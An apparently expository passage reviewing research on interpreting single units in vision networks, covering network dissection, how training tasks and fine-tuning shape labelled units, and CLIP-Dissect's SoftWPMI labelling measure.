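Human tests are too expensive for whole networks. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, therefore replaces the participants with a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For the units from the 2023 study, its scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results. The researchers also used it to pick the units in two networks that would be easiest and hardest to interpret, and tests with new participants confirmed the prediction.

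A 2024 study scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units from 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of −0.54 between accuracy and average score. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 29% of the variation between models. The models also differ in age, architecture and training data, so the correlation doesn't show that higher accuracy makes units harder to interpret.

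The models differed mostly in their worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in almost every model, but some models also had a large group of units that scored only slightly above chance. An average over units can hide such a group, and so can a count of unique detectors, because it ignores unlabelled units.

Wider layers also had higher scores, which fits the results for the widened AlexNets. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between relative width and score was 0.94, but the researchers calculated it after averaging the layers into five groups, which hides most of the variation. They acknowledge that depth or another factor could explain the correlation. The 2023 comparison of two ResNet-50s tested width more directly and found little effect, but it covered only one pair of networks.

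The same study found that convolutional layers scored slightly higher than batch normalisation layers. This is weak evidence about the effect of training with batch normalisation. When a batch normalisation layer directly follows a convolution, it only rescales and shifts each unit's values, so the same images remain at the two extremes. The automatic score also uses the least activating images, so it may have the same baseline problem that Colin and colleagues found.

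### A test without a second image to rule out

Colin and colleagues designed a task in which participants can't succeed by elimination. After seeing what activates a feature, participants click where they expect it to be active in a new photograph. A click no better than chance scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. The researchers applied the test to six vision transformers, where the features were directions found by sparse autoencoders rather than single units.

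Of two transformers trained on labelled images, the larger scored 86 and the smaller 80, but this is only a single pair. Four newer models of about the same size as the larger transformer, trained with captions or without labels, scored between 71 and 80. Across all six models, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the clicking score was −0.48, but with so few models this could easily be due to chance.

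The best predictor was the concentration of a feature's activity, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Asking people to point at something may favour concentrated features, but models with more concentrated features also scored higher when participants described the features in words. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link of this kind for single units. The two studies used different tasks and features, so the effect of concentration may not extend to the units that network dissection labels.

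## The training task: scenes, objects, captions and self-supervision

The number of concepts in a layer also depends on what the network learns to do. Zhou and colleagues compared scene-trained and object-trained versions of all five architectures and found more unique detectors after scene training. They reason that a scene contains many objects, so a network that classifies scenes benefits from detecting many different ones.

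### Scenes and objects

The ResNet-152 trained on Places matches more distinct objects, but the one trained on ImageNet has more units that match an object. Many of those units share a label. Dogs probably contribute to this, since *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) groups 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes under "dog", for which Broden has a single label.

Broden's many scene photographs could also favour scene-trained networks. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the choice of photographs by dissecting one scene-trained ResNet-18 twice, once with 19,733 images from ADE and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names between the two runs.

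| Unit | Name from ADE | IoU | Name from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

The name from the other collection usually scored below 0.04, which makes it less likely that a unit responds to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the two collections simply contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE images.

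So the names units receive depend heavily on the photographs used, but this doesn't show that scene photographs favour scene networks. Nine of the ten units shown in the paper score higher on Pascal, which probably resembles the network's training images less. These are selected examples, however, and objects that fill more of the picture could also raise the scores. A direct test would dissect a Places network and an ImageNet network on each collection separately, but Ramaswamy and colleagues studied only a scene-trained network.

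In 2014, crowd workers who weren't using Broden found far more object units in the AlexNet trained on scenes than in the one trained on objects, so Broden can't be the cause of that gap. The two ResNets differ by only nine objects (84 against 75), and the choice of photographs and labels in Broden could well explain that.

### Learning without labels

Zhou and colleagues also dissected 12 networks trained on self-supervised tasks published between 2015 and 2017. All used AlexNet or a close variant, except the last one in the table, which used VGG.

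| Network | Task |
|---|---|
| Context | say where one patch of an image lies relative to another |
| Puzzle | put the shuffled pieces of an image back in place |
| Colourisation | restore colour to a grey image |
| Cross-channel | predict some of an image's colour channels from the others |
| Inpainting | fill in a missing region |
| Ego-motion and moving (two networks) | relate changes in the view to the camera's motion |
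| Video order | decide whether video frames are in the right order |
| Tracking | recognise a patch again later in a video |
| Object-centric | match object-like regions across video frames |
| Audio | predict a video's background sound from one frame |
| Transitive invariance | match patterns that stay the same across views and objects |

None of these networks had as many unique detectors as the AlexNet trained on Places365. They had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Bau and colleagues conclude that training on such tasks is much less effective at producing interpretable units than training on a large labelled dataset.

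The networks differ in their training images as well as their tasks, so the missing labels may not be the only cause. The texture counts are also less reliable than the object counts. Crowd workers mostly rejected the texture labels in conv5, so some of these "texture detectors" may respond to simple patterns that Broden does not label.

A few networks did develop units for objects and parts. The puzzle and colourisation networks had units for people's heads, and the audio network had units for people and cars.

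### A network that learned from sound

Owens, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Sight from Sound*, describe the audio network in detail. They trained it on 1.8 million frames from home videos and other clips on Flickr, in four steps:

1. They summarised 3.75 seconds of sound around each frame as 502 numbers, such as the average loudness in different frequency bands.
2. They sorted the summaries into 30 clusters of similar sounds.
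3. They discarded frames whose sound was far from the centre of its cluster.
4. They trained the network to predict the cluster from the frame alone.

Nobody chose the clusters, but many correspond to recognisable situations. One contains crowds of people talking, another water and loud wind, and a third quiet rooms with children.

Owens and colleagues then used the 2014 procedure to look for object units, accepting a unit if at least 60% of its top 60 images showed the same object. They found 91 object units in the sound network and 117 in a scene-trained network. In the sound network, 49 of the object units (54%) responded to objects with a characteristic sound, compared with 26 (22%) in the scene-trained network.

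By this measure, the sound network is much closer to the scene network than Bau and colleagues' description of self-supervised networks would suggest. Part of the reason is probably that Owens and colleagues used frames from the same video collection the network had trained on, whereas Broden's photographs come from other sources.

### Do units represent what the task requires?

Bau and colleagues propose that "emergent units represent concepts required to solve the primary task". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a randomly rotated layer has far fewer interpretable units but supports nearly the same accuracy. A task can therefore require information about beds without requiring a bed unit. A more defensible claim is that when training does produce units for concepts, those concepts tend to help with the task.

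The sound network is the best evidence for this among the self-supervised networks, because Owens and colleagues had a reason to expect units for noisy objects before they looked. But people may be more common in home videos than in the Places photographs, so the training images could explain part of the difference. Training a second network to colour the same frames and counting its units for noisy objects would separate the two explanations.

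The colourisation network is less convincing evidence. Bau and colleagues point out that it has almost no colour units, but this is because it receives only grey images. No unit can respond differently to a red car and a green one of the same brightness. The network's task is entirely about colour, so the hypothesis would, if anything, predict units for things with a typical colour, such as grass. Network dissection would name these units after the thing, not the colour.

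It is also easy to explain almost any result after the fact. Bau and colleagues suggest that recognising textures may be enough to colour an image, which would account for the many texture units. If the network had developed units for buses and bananas instead, one could say that knowing the object helps to choose its colour. Two findings would count against the hypothesis more clearly:

- many units for concepts that demonstrably don't help with the task;
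- nearly the same concepts after training on the same images for a very different task.

The absence of a unit for a useful concept would be weaker evidence, because the network could represent the concept with several units together.

### Learning from captions

Unlike an ImageNet label, which names only one thing in a picture, a caption usually mentions several. To find out what a network learns from captions, Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on COCO, which has five captions per photograph. They fed the ResNet's output into an LSTM, a network that produced the caption one word at a time, and trained the two together. Many object detectors appeared in the ResNet's last convolutional layer.

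This fits the idea that the task shapes the units, but the experiment had no control. The self-supervised networks were trained on different images and mostly used AlexNet, which has half as many units in its last convolutional layer as ResNet-18. A ResNet-18 trained on the same COCO photographs without captions would have been a fairer comparison.

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) ran a better-controlled test with a newer method. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together, so that the output for each image is more similar to the output for its own caption than to the outputs for other captions. Crabbé and colleagues counted the Broden concepts in the last layer of CLIP models and of supervised models with the same architecture, and found substantially more in the CLIP models.

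Crabbé and colleagues also examined ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet photographs with three kinds of text. The models trained with the photographs' original titles, or with titles and descriptions, had relatively many concepts, but a model whose text also included tags had barely more than a supervised ResNet-50. They suggest that the tags made the text less diverse, and that the number of concepts depends on the kind of text.

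These counts differ from counts of unique detectors because Crabbé and colleagues tested the directions that the final classifier uses, not single units. A direction counted as encoding a concept if it ranked images with the concept above an equal number without it, with an average precision of at least 0.9. The test also doesn't require overlap with the concept's mask. For a concept with only ten images, a random ranking would reach 0.9 about once in 700 tries, and each network has hundreds of directions, so some rare concepts may have passed by luck.

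Directions in CLIP models encoded an average of 3 to 16 concepts each, depending on the model, and more than 10 in most models. CLIP layers therefore contain information about many concepts, but a typical direction would be hard to label with a single concept.

### Object detectors and accuracy on new tasks

If object detectors are useful beyond the original task, networks with more of them should do better on new tasks. Bau and colleagues tested this with action40, a set of photographs of people doing things such as gardening and fishing. They ran the photographs through each network and trained a linear classifier to recognise the actions from the activations of the last convolutional layer. Zhou and colleagues later did the same with two scene datasets and one object dataset.

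Networks with more unique object detectors tended to be more accurate, but the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters. In that situation, a strong correlation can arise even if the number of detectors makes no difference within either group. Here is a made-up example with three networks in each:

| Training | Object detectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 4, 8, 12 | 20%, 24%, 20% |
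| Supervised | 40, 50, 60 | 50%, 54%, 50% |

Within each group, the correlation between detectors and accuracy is exactly zero. It is 0.95 across all six networks only because the supervised group is higher on both measures.

Any difference between the groups could produce such a pattern. Labels may improve accuracy in ways unrelated to object detectors. The supervised networks also include ResNet-152, whose much wider last layer provides both more detectors and more information for the new classifier. Showing that detectors matter would require a correlation within each group, preferably among networks of the same architecture, and neither paper reports one.

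The most accurate network on action40, the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, also broke the pattern, since it has fewer unique object detectors than the same architecture trained on Places. Bau and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends on both the number of concepts and how well they suit the new task. Results on the other datasets fit this explanation, since networks trained on Places did better on scenes and those trained on ImageNet did better on objects.

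### Contrastive learning

The self-supervised tasks from 2015 to 2017 are now obsolete. Contrastive methods such as MoCo and SimCLR replaced many of them around 2020. These methods make two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and train the network to give the copies similar outputs. If $q$ is the output for one copy and $k^+$ the output for the other, MoCo minimises

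$$-\log \frac{\exp(q\cdot k^+/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(q\cdot k/\tau)}$$

where the sum covers $k^+$ and the outputs for thousands of other images, and $\tau$ is a constant. The value is small when $q$ is close to $k^+$ and far from the rest.

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *UniMoCo*, extended this method so that images with the same label also count as matches. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with labels for 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the images, then dissected the networks. With 0%, the method is the same as MoCo v2. Unlike the comparisons from 2017, this experiment varies how many images are labelled while keeping the images, the architecture and the kind of training fixed.

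The number of unique detectors showed no clear trend and was highest with 10% of the labels. The total number of detectors rose with the share of labels, so the additional labels mostly produced more units for concepts the layer already covered. Even without labels, the network had more detectors in total than a ResNet-50 trained on all the labels in the standard way, so this comparison did not show the gap that Bau and colleagues found.

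This also counts somewhat against the idea that the task determines the units, because adding labels changed the task but hardly changed the number of concepts the networks matched. But Dai and colleagues report only the number of concepts, so the concepts themselves could differ between the networks.

The same networks show that the link between detectors and accuracy depends on the new task.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier | Average precision in finding objects in COCO |
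|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, no labels | 71.1% | 39.0 |
| Contrastive, 60% of labels | 76.2% | 39.8 |
| Contrastive, all labels | 76.4% | 39.6 |
| Standard, all labels | 76.5% | 38.2 |

The contrastive network trained without labels has more detectors than the standard one and is slightly better at finding objects in COCO, but clearly worse at classifying ImageNet images.

*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) compares more self-supervised methods by how closely a whole representation, rather than each unit, corresponds to human concepts. MoCo v3 scored highest among the ResNet-50s. Longer training raised the scores of SimCLR and MoCo v2, and methods that sort images into clusters during training ranked above others with similar accuracy. Vision transformers scored higher still, by more than their accuracy would suggest.

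### DINO and its successors

DINO trains a vision transformer by self-distillation. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" on different crops of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINOv2 and DINOv3 build on this approach. Dorszewski and colleagues found that objects, animals and plants dominate DINOv2's late layers, so the old description of self-supervised networks as mostly texture detectors no longer fits these successors. It is less certain whether their single units represent concepts as clearly as those in supervised networks.

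*The Signs Were Always There* compares DINOv2 with a supervised transformer of the same architecture. For each of 12 broad categories, such as cats and furniture, the paper measures how well single dimensions, the transformer's equivalent of units, separate images of the category from other images. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random image from the category ranks above a random image from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

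| | DINOv2 | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Categories with at least one dimension above 0.70 | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Best dimension for primates | 0.819 | 0.808 |
| Best dimension for dogs | 0.666 | 0.758 |
| Dimensions above 0.70 for cats | 26 | 48 |

The supervised network had the better top dimension for nine of the 12 categories, but this comparison favours it because the categories are groups of ImageNet classes, which it was trained to tell apart. DINOv2, which was trained without labels, did nearly as well on many of them. This supports the paper's conclusion that classification sharpens this organisation but doesn't create it.

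Other results favour DINO. *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (2024) reports that a small DINO transformer supported more accurate explanations in terms of visual attributes than a supervised one, although its overall performance was slightly lower. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that DINO's attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer draws on each part of an image, matched the outlines of objects with an IoU of 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for a supervised transformer. But attention maps combine information from many dimensions, so DINO could locate objects well without having any object units. And when *LINE* searched for the best label for each of 100 units, the labels fitted DINOv3 and a supervised transformer equally well.

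People still find the supervised features easier to understand. In the clicking test by Colin and colleagues, which didn't use single units, a supervised transformer scored 86, compared with 71 for a DINOv2 of about the same size. Participants also agreed less in their written descriptions of DINOv2's features, though they were more confident in those descriptions than in the ones they wrote for any other model.

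Training with captions did not close this gap either, since CLIP scored 79.7 and SigLIP, another model trained on images with text, scored 71.4. DINOv3 scored 79.6. Its training explicitly encourages features that describe small regions of the image, and Colin and colleagues consider this a likely reason it scored higher than DINOv2.

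## How labelled units form in training and change in fine-tuning

To find out when labelled units appear, Bau and colleagues dissected conv5 of one AlexNet at many points during its training on Places205. Zhou and colleagues later extended these measurements from 2.4 million to 3 million training steps.

### Snapshots of one network

Each training step processes a batch of 256 images and updates the network's weights once. Places205 has 2.4 million images, so a full pass takes about 9,400 steps.

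| Step | Images processed | Passes through the data | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,446 | 0.6 million | 0.3 | One unit already matches snowy mountains |
| 10,000 | 2.6 million | 1.1 | Object and part detectors begin to appear |
| 300,000 | 77 million | 32 | Standard training ends |
| 3,000,000 | 768 million | 320 | The extended series ends |

Object and part detectors therefore begin to appear after about one pass through the data, only 3% of the way through standard training.

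Zhou and colleagues plot the number of detectors alongside the network's validation accuracy, but comment only on when detectors begin to appear. If the two curves rose together, that would be weak evidence that detectors improve accuracy, because many other things about a network change as it learns.

The series also covers only one training run. The three retrained copies of this network ended up with similar numbers of detectors, but Zhou and colleagues don't report when those detectors appeared.

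### Roads before cars

Zhou and colleagues also followed six individual units. Unit 138 matched snowy mountains by step 2,446, when the network had processed about a quarter of the training images. This is earlier than the general onset at 10,000 steps, probably because that onset refers to objects and parts, while "mountain snowy" is the name of a scene category. Units 74 and 108 both matched "road" at first, but unit 74 later matched "car" and unit 108 matched "airplane".

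Bau and colleagues found no evidence that units move from one category of concept to another during training. Conv5 units did not become texture or material detectors before they became object or part detectors. The two road units are consistent with this, because they changed concepts but stayed within one category: "road", "car" and "airplane" are all objects in Broden.

This is only weak evidence against a texture stage. A road is mostly a flat grey surface, so a unit could match it by colour and texture alone, as many object units in early layers probably do. An early stage of units that respond to common colours could also be missed, because the ceiling on the IoU makes such units hard to label.

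A label can also change abruptly while the unit changes gradually. In a made-up example, roads cover 4% of the pixels, cars cover 1%, and the unit's mask covers 0.5%. The part of the mask on roads stays the same, while the part on cars grows.

| Part of the mask on roads | Part of the mask on cars | IoU with "road" | IoU with "car" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.071 | 0.034 | road |
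| 60% | 20% | 0.071 | 0.071 | tie |
| 60% | 30% | 0.071 | 0.111 | car |

The label changes from "road" to "car" at 20%, although nothing special happens to the unit at that point. Even in the last row, twice as much of the mask is on roads as on cars. The unit could keep changing until it responded only to cars, and its label would stay the same. A history of labels therefore shows the order in which concepts became the unit's best match, but not how quickly the unit changed.

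### Fine-tuning in both directions

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished network on new data instead of starting from random weights. Since the new task usually has different classes, researchers replace the layer that computes the class scores and let training adjust the rest. This is especially useful when the new dataset is small, because the network can reuse much of what it has learned.

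Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365 and a Places365-trained AlexNet on ImageNet. Both datasets are large, so the fine-tuned networks were about as accurate as networks trained from scratch, but they reached that accuracy faster.

| | ImageNet to Places365 | Places365 to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of unique object detectors | falls at first, then keeps rising | falls slowly |
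| Conv5 units that keep their concept | 139 of 256 (54%) | 135 of 256 (53%) |
| Examples of units that change | dog to horse, dog to cow | hair to dog |

The overall trends fit the earlier finding that scene-trained networks match more kinds of objects. The initial fall could be because some units lose their old concept before they match a new one, but Zhou and colleagues don't test this.

In the other direction, several units turned into dog detectors, so the number of different objects detected could fall even if every unit kept a label. The slow fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the units became harder to interpret.

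Some changes suit the new task. For example, two units that had matched dogs came to match horses and cows, which appear in Places categories such as pasture and corral. This supports the idea that units tend to match concepts that help with the task.

### What the old and new concepts have in common

When a network trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on Places365, 117 units came to match a different concept. Zhou and colleagues sorted these units by what their old and new concepts had in common.

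| Similarity | Units | Share of changed units |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 47 | 40% |
| Texture | 31 | 26% |
| Colour | 18 | 15% |
| Type of object | 13 | 11% |
| No clear pattern | 8 | 7% |

For 82% of the changed units, the old and new concepts looked alike in shape, texture or colour. Unit 15, for example, responded to white dogs before fine-tuning and to waterfalls afterwards, both of which can appear as large white areas with fine streaks. Only 11% of the changed units moved to a similar type of object.

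In between, the label of unit 15 changed to "white" and then to "crystalline", a texture. So at least one unit passed through colour and texture labels before getting an object label, which Bau and colleagues had not seen in the network trained from scratch. One possible explanation is that the unit kept responding to white, finely textured areas while its preference for dogs faded and its preference for waterfalls grew. Adapting a filter that already responds to part of the new pattern may be easier than building one from nothing, since training changes the weights in small steps.

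The breakdown would be better evidence for this if Zhou and colleagues had said how they judged similarity and how often unrelated concepts would pass as similar. Most objects share a rough shape, texture or colour with many others, and people are good at finding themes, as the 2013 study of random directions showed. A test could mix the real pairs with shuffled pairs, which combine one unit's old concept with another unit's new one, and have people sort them all without knowing which were real. If far more than 7% of the shuffled pairs had no clear pattern, the similarity within the real pairs would be meaningful.

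### How often labels change without new data

Almost half of the units changed their concept in each direction, but some of these changes may have little to do with the new dataset. A unit's label can change when two concepts have almost the same IoU, which is more likely if the unit doesn't match any concept well.

The counts probably include many units that match their concepts only weakly. In the Places-trained AlexNet on the group's website, only 102 of the 256 conv5 units have a label above the 0.04 cut-off. If the Places network in the fine-tuning experiment was similar, at least 33 of the 135 units that "kept their concept" started below the cut-off. The 121 units that changed could also include many weak matches.

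Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how stable labels are when the network doesn't change. They drew 100 random samples with replacement from the labelled images, each as large as the original set, so each sample repeated some images and left out about 37% of them. They dissected each unit once per sample and recorded how often its most common label came up.

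| Network | Average frequency of the most common label | Labels needed to cover 90% of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 7.0 |

ConvNeXt is also the network in which rotating the axes did not reduce the share of interpretable units. Its unstable labels are another sign that its single units have no special status compared with other directions.

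For ResNet-50, these figures imply that two random samples would give a unit the same label between 63% and 79% of the time. If all units are equally stable, the chance that both samples produce the most common label is 79.2% squared, which gives the lower figure. By comparison, 54% of units kept their concept when AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was fine-tuned on Places365. The comparison is imperfect because Zhou and colleagues could use the same Broden images before and after fine-tuning, and AlexNet's labels may be more or less stable than ResNet's. Still, labels change often enough between samples that one can't attribute all 117 changes to the new data.

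The missing control is a network that continues training on its original data for the same number of steps and with the same step size. If 180 of its 256 units kept their labels, the new dataset would account for a difference of only 41 units. The extended Places205 series could provide an approximate baseline, since it follows one network for 2.7 million steps after standard training ends, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how many units kept their labels over that period.

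Random label changes are unlikely to explain everything, though, because they would not make the number of unique object detectors rise when fine-tuning in one direction and fall in the other, or turn several units into dog detectors in the network fine-tuned to ImageNet. The exact share of units that changed is more doubtful, partly because it comes from a single architecture with only one fine-tuned network reported per direction.

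### An early peak in interpretability

Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over ImageNet with their automatic score, which uses a model of visual similarity in place of human participants. If $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the sets of images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ are new images of the same two kinds, the estimated probability of telling the new images apart correctly is

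$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the average visual similarity between an image and a set, $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to human results, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the four similarities cancel out, $p$ is 0.5, the same as guessing. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such pairs.

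The average score was above 0.5 even before training, when the units depended strongly on colour. It jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass through the data and then declined for the rest of training, while accuracy kept improving. The early jump came mainly from the later layers.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple patterns, such as colours and basic shapes, because these help a little with classification. Blue, for instance, makes a fish more likely. Later, the network replaces these with more complex patterns that are harder for people to recognise. The images that activated units whose scores fell sharply after the second pass fit this explanation. But the researchers describe it as a hypothesis, and the score may share the weakness that Colin and colleagues found in the human test.

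In the AlexNet snapshots, object detectors only begin to appear after 2.6 million images, about twice as many as the ResNet had processed at its peak. The two results may still be compatible, because the methods measure different things. A unit that responds to blue can score very high on Zimmermann and colleagues' measure, while network dissection may give it no label. If the unit later responds to boats on water, its score may fall even as it becomes an object detector. Applying both methods to the same snapshots would show whether this happens.

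### Units that matter early and less later

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found a similar early peak in class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to others. In ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data. Over the next few passes, it fell again in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Network dissection's snapshots cover only conv5, so they would not show a rise and fall limited to earlier layers.

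The researchers also removed units at different points in training. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units did more damage at the beginning of training than later, but removing random units did more damage throughout. In the last group of layers, removing the selective units continued to do more damage than removing random ones until the end of training.

Penalising selectivity from the start of training made the finished network significantly less accurate, but starting the penalty at the fifth pass through the training data made little difference. The drop in accuracy qualifies an earlier result by Leavitt and Morcos, who reduced selectivity in smaller networks with little loss of accuracy or even a gain. These findings also mean that removing units from a finished network can't show whether they were important for training it.

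Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units in early layers serve as temporary shortcuts. Early in training, the early and late layers represent images in similar ways, so the late layers can pass on class information from the early ones. The similarity between layers fell at about the same time as selectivity, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Class selectivity also differs from matching a concept, so the experiment can't show whether early units for roads or snowy mountains help a network learn.

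### Following concepts across snapshots

Comparing labels is a crude way to track how a unit changes, because two labels are either the same or different. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead placed units from different networks and stages of training on a common map in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*. Units that respond strongly to the same images lie close together, so the distance a unit moves indicates how much it has changed.

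On this map, a well-trained VGG-16 formed and refined its concepts gradually. Another, trained with overly large steps, quickly lost most of its concepts. In a third, trained without dropout, accuracy on the training images rose quickly while the concepts changed slowly, a sign that the network was memorising images. These are only three networks, but they suggest that changes in the units can reveal a training problem that does not show up in training accuracy.

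Park and colleagues also estimated which changes in units matter for a class. For each unit, they calculated the share of the class's images in which a small shift of the unit's activation map towards its later state would raise the class score. For "bow tie", the important changes included units that moved from abstract patterns to hands, necks and faces. More than 70% of the bow-tie images show a person wearing one, which helps explain this result.

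Concepts can also move from one unit to another. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP with 55,296 output features, of which only about 0.5% are active for a typical image. They examined the features after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. One feature responded most strongly to goatees at first, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham. When it switched to Beckham, another feature became the match for Gosling. A count of unique concepts does not change when a concept moves between features, so a stable count can hide a lot of change in individual units.

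Qin and colleagues selected these examples by hand and don't report how many features changed in this way. Their earliest snapshot comes after roughly 130 million image-text pairs, about 50 times as many images as the AlexNet had processed when its first object detectors appeared.

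## Labelling units with CLIP, captioning models and language models

Broden has no masks for individual people, so network dissection could not have labelled a unit "Ryan Gosling" or "David Beckham". To add these labels, someone would have to outline each man in many photographs. The segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 has the same limit, because it recognises only concepts that people outlined in its training data.

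Since 2022, several methods have labelled units without using masks. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) distinguishes between those that use CLIP to choose from a list of words and those that use a generative language model to write a description. In both cases, the link between images and words comes from pictures with text attached, which are much easier to collect than masks.

### CLIP

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has an image network that turns an image into a list of numbers, or vector, and a text network that turns a word or sentence into a vector of the same length. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

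*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of $N$ captioned images, training raises the similarity of the $N$ matching image-caption pairs and lowers the similarity of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs. Learning to match captions to images was about four times as efficient as learning to predict the captions' words.

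A trained CLIP model can compare any image with any text, even if nobody has labelled the image. But it gives only one similarity score for a photograph and the word "lamp", and doesn't mark where the lamp is.

### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use these similarities to name units. Their method needs the network to be examined, a set of images without labels, and a list of words. It has three steps:

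1. Compute the similarity $P_{i,m} = I_i \cdot T_m$ for every image $i$ and word $m$, where $I_i$ and $T_m$ are their CLIP vectors. The result is a matrix $P$ with one row per image and one column per word.
2. Run the same images through the network and average each activation map over its positions. Each unit $k$ then has a list $q_k$ with one number per image.
3. Compare $q_k$ with every column of $P$ and name the unit after the word whose column is most similar.

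If a unit is most active on the images that CLIP rates as most similar to "zebra", it gets the name "zebra". The standard version compares the 20,000 most common English words with the images in Broden and ImageNet's validation set, about 113,000 images and 2.3 billion similarities in total. But CLIP processes each image and each word only once, and the same similarity matrix is used for every unit. Users can add a concept by adding a line to a text file.

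CLIP-Dissect labelled all 3,904 units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in 3 minutes and 50 seconds on one graphics card. Network dissection took more than four hours on the same card.

### Cosine similarity and SoftWPMI

The third step depends on what "most similar" means. An obvious choice is the cosine of the angle between the unit's list and the word's column:

$$\cos(q_k, P_{:,m}) = \frac{\sum_i q_{k,i}\,P_{i,m}}{\lVert q_k\rVert\,\lVert P_{:,m}\rVert}$$

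This works badly. Oikarinen and Weng think the reason is that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. They propose a different measure, SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), which starts by turning CLIP's similarities into probabilities. For each image, the words compete with one another:

$$p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{aP_{i,m}}}{\sum_j e^{aP_{i,j}}}$$

with $a = 10$. Next, each image gets a probability $\pi_k(x)$ of belonging to the set that shows what unit $k$ responds to. This is 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, falls evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The fit between unit $k$ and word $t$ is then

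$$f_k(t) = \prod_x \big[1 + \pi_k(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big]$$

An image with $\pi_k(x) = 0$ contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. An image with $\pi_k(x) = 1$ would contribute exactly $p(t \mid x)$. Finally, SoftWPMI compares this fit with the average fit of the same word over all the units in the layer, $C$:

$$\text{SoftWPMI}(t, k) = \log f_k(t) - \lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} f_j(t)\Big)$$

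with $\lambda = 1$. The second term lowers the score of words that suit most of the layer's units, such as "photo".

A made-up case with four images and two words shows the difference. The unit responds to zebras, and both zebras happen to be standing on grass.

| Image | Unit's average activation | Similarity to "zebra" | Similarity to "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in a meadow | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
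| Zebra on a lawn | 8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Horse in a stable | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Car in a garage | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For SoftWPMI, suppose that only a unit's top two images count, with $\pi$ values of 0.998 and 0.97. Suppose also that the layer has one other unit, which responds most to the car and second most to the horse.

| | "zebra" | "grass" |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Fit with this unit | 0.965 | 0.00095 |
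| Average fit over both units | 0.729 | 0.0124 |
| SoftWPMI | 0.28 | −2.57 |

Cosine similarity selects "grass" because of the horse image. This image hardly activates the unit, but its similarity to "zebra" is fairly high because a horse looks somewhat like a zebra. Without it, "zebra" would score slightly higher than "grass". SoftWPMI leaves the horse image out when it computes the fit with this unit, and "zebra" scores much higher than "grass" on both zebra images.

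Oikarinen and Weng tested the measures on the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit stands for one class and its correct name is known. The table shows how often each measure picked the right name from 1,000 options. WPMI is the version without soft probabilities, in which an image either belongs to the unit's set or doesn't.

| Measure | ImageNet images | CIFAR-100 images | Average over four image sets |
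|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 15.9% | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 23.8% | 61.2% |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 46.2% | 76.8% |

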